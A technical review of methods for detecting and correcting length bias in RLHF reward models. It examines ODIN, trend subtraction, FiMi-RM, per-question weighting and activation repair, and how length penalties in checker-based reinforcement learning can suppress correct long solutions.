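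The policy trained on the new reward model did better than these figures would suggest. Its answers were 45% shorter than those of a policy trained on the old one, yet its raw win rate was higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%. Its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%. The raw rate is more persuasive because it isn't adjusted to favour short answers. It suggests that much of the missing text was padding, though answers to questions that needed a long response may have got worse.

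### Separate heads for quality and length

A reward model's last layer, called its head, turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a number. Chen and colleagues gave their model two heads, one for quality and one for length, and trained the sum of the two scores to predict which answer people preferred. Additional loss terms pushed the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one, and kept the two heads' weights from overlapping. After training, they discarded the length head and used only the quality score.

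The method doesn't need a penalty constant during reinforcement learning, but its target of zero correlation between quality score and length rests on a strong assumption. If longer answers in the training data really are better on average, the quality head can't score them higher on average and still meet that target.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. The correlation between length and reward fell to −0.03, while overall accuracy slipped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. They also split the test pairs by which answer people had preferred:

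| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

This split could reveal harm to long answers, and the first column shows a loss of 4.4 points. The ordinary model probably got some of the lost verdicts right only by favouring length. In other cases, ODIN may have underrated good answers.

The same figures show how often each model chose the longer answer, because each mistake in the second column means the model chose the longer one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, while the ordinary model chose it in about 78% and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN still chose the longer answer more often than people did, even though its rewards had almost no overall correlation with length. This is decent evidence against a general overcorrection, but it doesn't show that ODIN chose the longer answer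 in the right pairs.

The other tests are less informative. Eight students compared policies that wrote answers of similar average length, and preferred the ones trained with ODIN. The students' instructions listed efficiency and brevity among the criteria, so they might not have objected to missing detail. Scores on benchmarks with known answers, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, barely changed. This shows that the policy hadn't lost knowledge, but not that the reward model scored long correct answers fairly.

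### Subtracting the trend after training

Huang and colleagues correct an existing reward model without retraining it. They score a large batch of answers, plot reward against length, and fit a smooth curve through the points with locally weighted regression, which gives nearby points the most influence. The curve gives the typical reward at each length, and they subtract it:

corrected reward = reward − typical reward for an answer of that length

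Suppose answers of 2,000 characters typically get a reward of 1.8 and answers of 500 characters typically get 0.9. After subtracting the typical reward for each length, a long answer with a reward of 2.5 ends up with 0.7 and a short answer with a reward of 1.7 ends up with 0.8, so the short answer now ranks higher.

This is fair if the whole trend is bias. Huang and colleagues state that they assume the true difference in quality between two answers is zero on average, whatever their lengths. If long answers in the batch are more often right, the method subtracts some of that quality too, as with the slope of β + k in the earlier calculation.

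Unlike a fixed penalty, trend subtraction adapts to the reward model. OffsetBias had almost no length bias, and its correlation with length stayed at −0.04 after the subtraction. If a reward model favoured short answers, subtracting the trend would raise the scores of long ones.

In the best-known result, combining trend subtraction with a length penalty raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. Trend subtraction alone raised them by 2.93 points, and the penalty alone by 2.18.

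RewardBench is poorly suited to detecting overcorrection, however, because its better answers tend to be short. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% overall and 90% on Chat Hard, so almost any shift towards brevity will raise the score of a model biased towards long answers. Huang and colleagues varied how much of the trend they subtracted, and the average gain was largest, at 3.14 points, when they subtracted 1.4 times the full trend. By their own assumption, this overcorrects and leaves the reward model biased towards short answers.

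Their training experiments are better evidence. They used original and corrected rewards to choose preference pairs for DPO, then tested the resulting policies on eight benchmarks, including grade-school maths problems and other questions with known answers. These are the average scores:

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original reward | Length penalty | Trend subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
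| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 62.7 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

DPO lowered every score, but both corrections made the drop smaller. If either had made the policies much worse at reaching correct answers, these tests would probably have shown it. They could still have missed a loss of explanation, because a maths benchmark scores a correct answer the same whether it has two lines of working or ten. An average over eight benchmarks can also hide a fall on one of them.

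The length-controlled win rates also rose, by 7 to 10 points with trend subtraction, but that doesn't settle the question.

### Fitting a curve during training

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) correct for the trend between length and reward during training, using a three-stage method called FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model, with its length bias intact. Next, they train a very small network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. Finally, they continue training the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. In this last stage they alternate between training the two models, so that the small network can pick up any trend that remains.

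The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. If this curve is mostly bias, a fixed penalty per token would correct it poorly. A penalty large enough to correct the steep part would also lower the score of a 500-token answer for hundreds of tokens that hadn't raised it.

Huang and colleagues' method uses a series of local regressions, which can follow a curve, so it is a little unfair of Zhao and colleagues to count it among those that assume a linear trend. The more flexible fit helped only modestly. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, the length-controlled win rate fell from 72.6% to 71.7%.

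They tested the reward models on preference pairs about helpful and harmless replies. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of them. The table gives each model's reported accuracies and an estimate of how often it chose the longer answer, calculated from those accuracies as for ODIN.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Chose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
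| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

FiMi-RM's accuracy fell by 7 points with Qwen and 12 with Gemma on the pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model should score lower on these pairs once it stops using length as a shortcut, since choosing by length alone would score 100%. They therefore don't see the drop as a loss of judgement. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because a model that marked down thorough answers would show the same drop.

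In the last column, FiMi-RM with Qwen chose the longer answer about as often as people did. With Gemma, it did so slightly less often. That would be a mild overcorrection if people's choices are the standard, and might be about right if people are themselves biased toward longer answers. Neither figure suggests a strong preference for short answers. But the labels record which answer people liked, and a person can prefer a long wrong answer, so the test still doesn't measure how FiMi-RM treats correct answers.

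Policies trained or selected with FiMi-RM produced shorter answers and had higher win rates, with and without length control. In one reinforcement learning experiment, the average answer shrank from 1,285 to 999 characters while the raw win rate rose from 72.7% to 75.9%. The rise in the raw rate is a good sign, as it was for Kim and colleagues' policy. But answers this short leave little room for long explanations, so the result may not hold for questions that need them.

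Zhao and colleagues doubt that zero is the right correlation. They write in their discussion of limitations that people often prefer thorough explanations with supporting evidence to brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for a longer answer. Both would make length correlate positively with real preference, so a method that forces the correlation to zero would overcorrect even when it works perfectly. Bu and colleagues similarly argue that earlier corrections lost accuracy because they neglected the legitimate influence of length.

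### Comparing length with the request

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, also argue that length is sometimes part of an answer's quality, as when a user asks for at most 50 words. They try to teach the reward model when length matters.

They first showed that ordinary reward models relied little on the question. When they replaced each prompt with an unrelated one, the models still matched the human label about 60% of the time, close to their accuracy with the right prompt, and chose the same answer in at least 85% of cases. The models had learned to favour longer answers, but they were no better than chance at telling which of two answers obeyed a length limit.

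Cai and colleagues added length limits to the prompts and trained reward models on pairs in which one answer obeyed the limit. The models quickly learned to enforce the limits but became worse at judging content.

Their own method compares two prompts for the same answer. In one training example, the 31-word answer that shows the working for the £80 coat should score higher for the plain question than for the same question with a ten-word limit. An answer that people had rejected should instead score higher when the prompt includes a length limit that the answer meets than when the prompt has no limit. Because the answer is identical on both sides of each comparison, the model can't succeed by favouring long or short text and has to compare the length with the request.

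This method targets length more precisely than a penalty does, and it allows long answers to be better than short ones. But it covers only requests that state a length. A student who needs to see the working rarely asks for "at least 30 words", so the model has to learn that need from ordinary preference data, which may still contain a length bias.

Cai and colleagues also built a better test than most. In their original test data, the preferred answer was longer in 60% of pairs, so always choosing the longer one would score about 60%. They had GPT-4o rewrite each pair into two versions, one in which the preferred answer was longer and one in which it was shorter. Always choosing the longer answer, or always choosing the shorter, would then score 50%. Most ordinary reward models scored below 60% on the rewritten pairs.

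Cai and colleagues report that their reward model outperformed both ordinary models and ODIN across several model families. Simply favouring brevity can't explain a higher score on the rewritten pairs, because a model that does so tends to lose on the half with longer winners what it gains on the other half. The average could still hide a loss on the half with longer winners, so the two halves need separate scores. As in the other rewriting tests, GPT-4o may have changed more than the length, in which case the original label might no longer be right.

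## Reward models that mark down long correct answers

A reward model whose scores barely correlate with length may have lost its length bias, or it may have started to mark down answers that needed to be long. Two studies, by Bu and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, tried to distinguish these cases, and both report overcorrection. Bu and colleagues used natural answers that people had compared, but the comparisons don't record which answers were correct. Fein and colleagues used maths solutions with known answers, but a language model had artificially lengthened the long ones.

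### Corrected models that agree less with people

Bu and colleagues trained three reward models on WebGPT, a collection of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. Each started from Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. One had no correction for length, one learned from pairs balanced by length, and one used ODIN, which learns a separate length score and then discards it. They sorted the test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or shorter answer. The last column below is an estimate from their figures, which imply that people preferred the longer answer in about 59% of pairs.

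| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer preferred | Errors, shorter preferred | Chose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 74% |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 48% |

Bu and colleagues label a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" otherwise. They introduce these as kinds of question, saying that someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. But they didn't use the question to assign the labels, so a pair counts as length-sensitive even if the longer answer won only because the shorter one was wrong.

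This makes the rise in errors from 19% to 45% much less alarming than it looks. As with FiMi-RM, a model that stops relying on length will make more errors in one group and fewer in the other. A model that had no length preference and judged both groups equally well would have the same error rate in each, and ODIN's two rates are fairly close.

The fall in overall accuracy is harder to explain away. Balancing lowered it by 3.2 points and ODIN by 4.3, which left both models about as accurate as always picking the longer answer. Both also chose the longer answer less often than people did. On the OpenAssistant data that ODIN's developers used, ODIN still chose the longer answer more often than people did, so the same method can correct too little on one dataset and too much on another.

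Some of the lost accuracy may be harmless. If people picked some long answers just because they were long, a fair reward model would match their choices less often and score lower. The training may also have gone less well for reasons unrelated to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when Singhal and colleagues balanced the same dataset, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Such a large difference between two attempts at the same method suggests that the details of training matter a lot. The lower accuracy shows that the corrected models lost information about what people preferred, but not that they marked down correct answers.

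### What the policies learned

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model, again starting from Vicuna-7B. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The last row shows their own method, which weights length differently for each question.

| Policy | Average tokens | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
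| Ordinary reward model | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced pairs | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive weight | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The balanced-pairs policy wrote shorter answers than the model it started from and, as one would expect, lost more often on the length-sensitive questions. It lost 56% of comparisons and won 20% on those questions, compared with 34% lost and 30% won on the others.

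The balanced-pairs policy's answers were less than half as long as its opponent's, so it may have lost some comparisons because GPT-4o, the judge, favours length. But length can't explain all the losses, because the untrained policy wrote much longer answers than the balanced-pairs policy and did worse against the same opponent. Training on balanced pairs therefore seems to have improved the answers, but by less than training on the ordinary reward model did.

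The test was also small. All the percentages for the two groups of questions are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions in each. With 100 questions in total, a 45–25 defeat is unlikely to be due to chance, but the adaptive method's 37–28 win easily could be, and ODIN's result is close to a draw.

ODIN's developers had reported better results, but they compared policies that wrote answers of similar length, whereas Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same step of training, so both results could be right. Kim and colleagues also tried ODIN on a different model, and *Reward Bias Substitution* quotes their length-controlled win rates of 12.2% for ODIN and 19.0% for ordinary training. But the untrained model scored 17.0%, so ODIN training may simply have failed in that case.

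### A different weight for each question

Bu and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on treating length the same way for every question. Their remedy, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), starts like ODIN by learning separate scores for quality and length. Instead of throwing the length score away, it adds some of it back:

reward = quality score + weight for this question × length score

A small extra layer takes only the question as input and outputs the weight. The layer learns to set this weight from the same preference pairs as the rest of the model, because a good weight makes the preferred answer more likely to score higher than the rejected one. Nobody has to label questions as needing long or short answers.

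In the £80 coat example, suppose the quality score is 2.0 for every answer that gives the right price, and the length score is 1.0 for the two longer answers and 0.1 for "£54." If someone just asks for the price, the weight might be zero, and all three answers tie. If someone asks how the discounts combine, the weight might be 0.6. The answer with the working then gets 2.6 and "£54." gets 2.06, which is what the student would want. But the padded answer also gets 2.6, because the weight depends on the question and both longer answers have the same length score. Only a difference in their quality scores would separate them.

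On WebGPT the method worked about as intended. It chose the longer answer in roughly 60% of pairs, close to the human figure, and its accuracy was a point higher than the ordinary model's. The other tests were less flattering:

| Test | Ordinary | Balanced pairs | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| RM-static (assistant conversations) | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
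| Stack (technical questions) | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B as base model | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B as base model | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

ALBM was more accurate than both older corrections on every test, but it beat the ordinary reward model on only two. So a question-dependent weight recovers most of the accuracy that a uniform correction loses, but it isn't clearly better than no correction if agreement with people is all that matters. Its advantage is that its rewards were less correlated with length than the ordinary model's on every test, which gives a policy less to gain from length alone.

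Bu and colleagues also tested whether the weights followed people's preferences. Using questions from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, they lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse. They measured how much a reward model's accuracy changed between the two versions. The ordinary model depended heavily on length in every forum, and ODIN depended on it less. ALBM's dependence more closely matched how strongly people's ratings correlated with length in each forum. This is encouraging, but the measure ignores the direction of the change, so a model that favoured short answers would get the same score as one that favoured long answers just as strongly.

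### Wrong answers that beat long correct ones

Fein and colleagues tested reward models on answers whose correctness they could check. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each question 100 times, and they picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then lengthened the correct solution to nearly three times its original length, or 477 words on average. The incorrect solution was about as long as the original correct one.

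The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

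DeBERTa, an older model released in 2023, has the usual bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% reflects that bias rather than skill at arithmetic.

The four newer models made the opposite mistake. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong solution above the correct one 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% when it was verbose. The wrong solution was the same in both comparisons, so on at least a quarter of the questions the model ranked the two correctly when the correct solution was concise but not when it was verbose. This is the clearest evidence so far of reward models marking down long correct answers.

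The cause is less certain. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected for verbosity when they curated the training data. That's a reasonable guess, but they didn't compare the same model trained with and without the curation, and DeBERTa differs from the others in many ways besides curation.

AllenAI-Llama-8B also favors longer answers in some cases. In Zhou and colleagues' rewriting test, where it appears as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, it lost 38.2% of its correct verdicts once the worse answer was the longer one. Unless the shortening removed a lot of useful content, the model overrates long answers on one kind of material and underrates them on another. Any single bonus or penalty for length would then make one of these errors worse.

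### What else changed in the long versions

The rewriter had instructions to add more explanation, thorough detail on each step and "additional context", and to make the solution at least two to three times as long. Few grade-school problems need a 477-word solution, so much of the extra text was probably padding. A reward model would be right to score a padded solution below the concise one, but not below an incorrect one.

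Even so, the percentages don't measure the size of the length penalty. As with a fixed penalty per token, even a small and fair deduction for padding reverses the ranking of two answers when their original scores are close. The errors come from the penalty combined with weak judgement of the maths.

The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes into some of the long versions. Fein and colleagues verified the concise solutions but do not describe checking the long versions, and the model that wrote them also produced the wrong solutions.

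Changes in tone could matter too. In another experiment, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, and the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Verbosity lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by about as much. If the rewriter added even occasional hedges along with the extra context, some of the apparent length penalty would be a penalty for expressing doubt.

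*RATE* demonstrates this kind of contamination by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asking GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, so comparing each original with its rewrite made the reward model seem to penalize opening vowels. This false effect grew with the number of typos. It almost vanished with double rewriting, because both versions then had clean spelling.

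A similar control would strengthen the maths test. Researchers could have the rewriter shorten the verbose solutions again, then compare each rewritten version with the same wrong answer. They could also add verbose wrong solutions. If a reward model ranked verbose correct solutions above verbose wrong ones 80% of the time, it could still follow the maths in a long answer, and the difference in length would probably explain its mistakes.

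### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. Before scoring an answer, a reward model converts the question and answer into a long list of numbers, h, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise correct solutions, and scaled the difference to unit length. The result, p, is the direction in which an activation tends to move when a solution gets longer.

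They then removed whatever part of each activation lies along that direction:

new h = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activation points towards "verbose". If the last layer is linear, as it usually is, the old reward is w · h plus a constant, where w holds the layer's weights. The new reward is then

new reward = old reward − (p · h)(w · p)

The factor w · p measures how much the model rewards verbosity. It is positive when the model favors long answers, so verbose answers lose points, and negative when the model marks them down, in which case verbose answers gain points. The same operation can therefore correct either error without anyone having to work out in advance which one the model makes.

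Here is an example in which the activations have only two numbers. The first measures verbosity and the second measures correctness, so p = (1, 0). The constant is zero and the weights are w = (−0.5, 1), so the model penalizes verbosity.

| Solution | Activation | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise correct | (0.5, 2.0) | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| Verbose correct | (3.0, 2.0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
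| Concise wrong | (0.5, 1.2) | 0.95 | 1.2 |

The change reverses the ranking, so the verbose correct solution now scores higher than the wrong one. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the method relies on one direction representing verbosity and little else. If p also partly represents careful explanation, removing it also reduces the reward for that.

On the maths test, the repair raised accuracy with verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and from 67.5% to 75.9% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Skywork-Llama-8B's gain of two points was not statistically significant. Accuracy with concise solutions changed by less than a point for all four models. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46% with both kinds of solution, as one would expect of a model that had been relying on length.

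This test was favourable because the researchers had found the direction using the same kind of lengthened maths solutions. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful loss, but they had set the threshold at 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

They also tested whether the repair led to better answers. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generated 64 solutions to each of 807 maths questions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on average, but all the improvement came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models stayed at about 69.4%.

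The repair fixed many mistakes in the controlled test but made no difference when the newer models chose among ordinary solutions. This is probably because, even before the repair, their scores had almost no correlation with length among the 64 solutions to a question. The newer models may penalise verbosity only when someone inflates a solution well beyond its natural size. But grade-school maths rarely needs long answers, so this doesn't rule out harm on questions that do. A more natural version of the main test could use the same 64 solutions and count how often each reward model scores a long correct solution below a shorter wrong one.

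For open-ended questions, the researchers calculated a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to AlpacaEval prompts. They compared each repaired model's picks with the original model's picks. Four models improved, with length-controlled win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse, at 46.2%, although it had gained the most on the maths test. Long and short natural answers differ in content as well as length, so the direction may have carried information that this model was using well.

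### Why the overall correlation can mislead

A reward model can penalize verbosity and still give higher scores to longer answers overall. All four newer models do this on RewardBench 2. The table compares the correlation between length and reward across the whole benchmark, the average correlation among answers to the same question, and the result of the controlled maths test.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all answers | AlpacaEval, same question | GSM8K, same question | Accuracy change with verbose correct |
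|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 | +34.2 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −25.0 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −7.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 | −13.9 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −11.8 points |

One reason is that the overall figure mixes different questions. Because only score gaps matter in a Bradley–Terry model, adding 10 points to every answer to one question would change none of its predictions, but it could change the overall correlation a great deal. Suppose a reward model scores these four correct answers:

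| Question | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 5 | 1.0 |
| What is the capital of France? | 40 | 0.6 |
| How do vaccines work? | 150 | 3.0 |
| How do vaccines work? | 300 | 2.6 |

The shorter answer gets the higher reward on both questions, but the correlation between length and reward across all four answers is 0.78, because the vaccine question has longer answers and higher rewards than the other question.

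The other reason applies even within a single question. Longer natural answers often contain more useful content, and the reward model may reward the content while penalizing the length. In the earlier notation, β is the effect of length alone and k is how fast quality rises with length. If β is −0.2 and k is 0.5 per 100 words, reward rises by 0.3 for every 100 words of natural answer, but adding 300 words of padding to a fixed answer lowers its reward by 0.6. A controlled edit is meant to isolate β from the β + k that a correlation measures.

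Both reasons probably apply to the Skywork models, whose correlations are smaller within questions but still positive on AlpacaEval. The maths test also uses different material from RewardBench 2, so a model may treat length differently there. A correlation of 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B is therefore consistent with its penalty for verbose maths solutions. The repair raised that correlation slightly, to 0.31, as expected from removing a penalty on long answers. Someone who looked only at the overall correlation would have concluded that the repair made the length bias worse.

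*RATE* found a similar gap in other reward models. Length seemed to matter much more in a simple comparison of scores for long and short answers than in the paper's double-rewriting test. *RATE* also examined OffsetBias, a reward model designed to remove several biases of an earlier one, FsfairX. Its length bias had fallen by less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalize complex answers, which would be worrying because thorough answers are often complex.

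### When the correction targets the wrong trend

Mixing questions can also cause overcorrection directly. Huang and colleagues use answers to many different questions to estimate the trend they subtract. When Fein and colleagues applied this method to the same five reward models, it cut the average size of the overall correlation with length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, all four newer models ended up favouring shorter ones, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.23.

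On the maths questions the method had the opposite effect. The newer models had been nearly neutral, but afterwards their correlations between length and reward within a question were between 0.07 and 0.15. AllenAI-Llama-8B's share of correct picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The overall trend sloped downwards, probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards, so subtracting it gave long solutions an unwarranted bonus. During training, a policy's answers are compared only with its other answers to the same question, so the trend within each question is what matters.

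Estimating that trend correctly still wouldn't guarantee a better policy. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with Fein and colleagues' paper, proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from overcorrection, even if the benchmark knows the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a simple case in which length has no value in itself but the reward model rewards it anyway. Removing that reward changes the average quality of the trained policy's answers by

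−c / τ

Here c is the covariance between length and quality in the policy's answers before training, and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that policy. If τ is 1 and c is −0.5, because the policy rambles when it can't solve a problem, the correction raises quality by 0.5. If c is +0.5 instead, because the policy writes more when it has more useful content to include, the correction lowers quality by 0.5. In this second case, the biased reward for length had been pushing the policy towards its better answers. The benchmark uses the same answers in both cases, so it gives the same score.

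To find out whether a correction lowers answer quality, researchers need to train a policy with the corrected reward model, or use the model to pick answers, and then measure the quality of the result. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 published corrections for length and other biases and finds that five lowered its measure of true quality in at least one setting. The five include the balanced-pairs method in Bu and colleagues' experiment and Fein and colleagues' repair, which is included because of AllenAI-Llama-8B's result on AlpacaEval. In both cases the measure of quality was a language model's preference, so neither result shows that the answers became less correct.

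## Length penalties on correct answers in reinforcement learning

When a reward model penalizes a long answer, it is often hard to tell whether the answer was right. In mathematics and a few other subjects, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares each final answer with a known solution. They use this kind of training for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The program gives each sampled solution a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a length term adjusts that reward. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward to get each solution's advantage. Researchers can therefore see exactly how the length term affects correct solutions.

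Developers add a length penalty when training against a checker because this training tends to make the reasoning longer and longer, and long reasoning is slow and expensive. The penalty doesn't correct a length bias, since a checker has none. Users rarely read most of the reasoning, so a penalty that is too strong does harm mainly by causing wrong answers, which tests that check only the final answer can measure fairly well.

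The design is still in use. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), for example, a correct solution keeps its full reward up to a threshold length, then loses reward steadily until it reaches a cap. Solutions to the same question can therefore get different advantages even if all are correct.

### How a correct solution gets a negative advantage

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, proves that a simple length reward can make training suppress correct solutions. A correct solution earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct solution in its group and 1 − λ if it is longer, while a wrong solution earns 0.

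Let p be the share of the group that is correct, and q the share of the correct solutions that count as short. The group's average reward is

p·q + p·(1 − q)·(1 − λ) = p·[1 − λ(1 − q)]

A long correct solution earns 1 − λ, so its advantage is negative when 1 − λ is below this average, which happens when

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q))

Vollmer set λ to 1/2, and splitting at the median makes q about 1/2. The threshold is then 0.5 / 0.75, or 2/3. The table works through a group of 16 solutions, first with 8 correct and then with 12. (Vollmer also divides the advantages by a positive number, which doesn't affect their signs.)

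| Solution | Reward | Advantage with 8 correct | Advantage with 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct | 1 | +0.625 | +0.4375 |
| Long correct | 0.5 | +0.125 | −0.0625 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −0.5625 |
| Group average | | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

Training makes the long correct solutions more likely when 8 solutions are correct but less likely when 12 are, even if their reasoning is just as good.

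With a lighter penalty, the reversal starts at a higher pass rate. It starts at 46% if long correct solutions receive 0.3 of the full reward, at 82% if they receive 0.7, and at 95% if they receive 0.9.

When 12 solutions are correct, a long correct solution has a negative advantage, but a wrong solution's advantage is nine times as far below zero. The update should therefore still move probability from wrong solutions to correct ones on the question itself. This reward never ranks a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

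Long correct solutions become less likely because they receive lower rewards than short ones. Subtracting the average reward doesn't cause this, since it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The risk is that the policy also shortens its solutions to other questions. If it learns on easy problems to stop after 1,000 tokens, it may also stop there on a problem that needs 3,000.

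### The Metis run

Vollmer, who built the Metis models alone, encountered the reversal while training Metis-1.6 Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model. The training had two relevant stages, and the first had already shown how brevity can spread from one kind of task to another. In that first stage, 75.3% of the prompts were function calls, formatting and instruction-following tasks, and the rest were mathematics, with no science. Most of these tasks need only 150 to 400 tokens. The policy learned to answer them briefly and began answering science questions briefly too, which it then answered less accurately.

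The second stage trained a "reasoning specialist" on mathematics and science with the length reward described above. The table shows accuracy at each point, with the median token count in brackets. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, HMMT and AIME are mathematics contests, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Checkpoint | GPQA Diamond | HMMT February 2026 | AIME | MMLU-Pro |
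|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.02% (13,857) | 39.39% (42,377) | 60.00% (23,400) | 56.14% (5,590) |
| After the first stage | 35.86% (978) | 12.12% (7,864) | 33.33% (2,224) | 53.43% (693) |
| Specialist, step 40 | 43.94% (1,122) | 36.36% (9,862) | 31.67% (4,073) | 57.29% (843) |
| Specialist, step 50 | 41.41% (1,002) | 42.42% (7,964) | 35.00% (3,541) | 57.00% (799) |
| Specialist, step 78 | 34.34% (676) | 24.24% | – | – |

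The specialist first recovered much of what the earlier stage had lost. Then GPQA Diamond fell from 43.94% at step 40 to 34.34% at step 78, and HMMT fell from 42.42% at step 50 to 24.24%. By step 78, the average pass rate in training had risen above 56.7%, and the rate for the easier groups had passed two thirds. The report attributes the decline to negative advantages on valid solutions of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. Vollmer argues that short reasoning can't have been the cause, since the model did well at step 40 with about 1,100 tokens on GPQA.

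The proof is sound, but the run is weak evidence that the reversal caused the decline, because it is a single run and the tests are small. The percentages correspond to a fall from 87 to 68 correct answers out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, and from 14 to 8 out of 33 on HMMT. Scores on tests this small are very noisy. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model 64 times on a 30-problem contest, and its best and worst scores were more than 20 points apart.

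There was also no comparison run without the length reward. Some groups had probably passed two thirds long before step 78, while the scores were still rising. The reasoning would have kept getting shorter even if every correct solution had kept a positive advantage, because shorter solutions would still have had larger advantages.

### Clamping the advantage

Vollmer's remedy is one line of code, which raises any negative advantage of a correct solution to zero:

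advantage of a correct solution = max(0, advantage)

The clamp weakens the pressure towards brevity but doesn't remove it. In the group with 12 correct solutions, it raises the long ones from −0.0625 to 0 and changes nothing else. Training no longer directly lowers the probability of the long ones, but it still makes the short ones more likely, and some of that probability has to come from the long ones.

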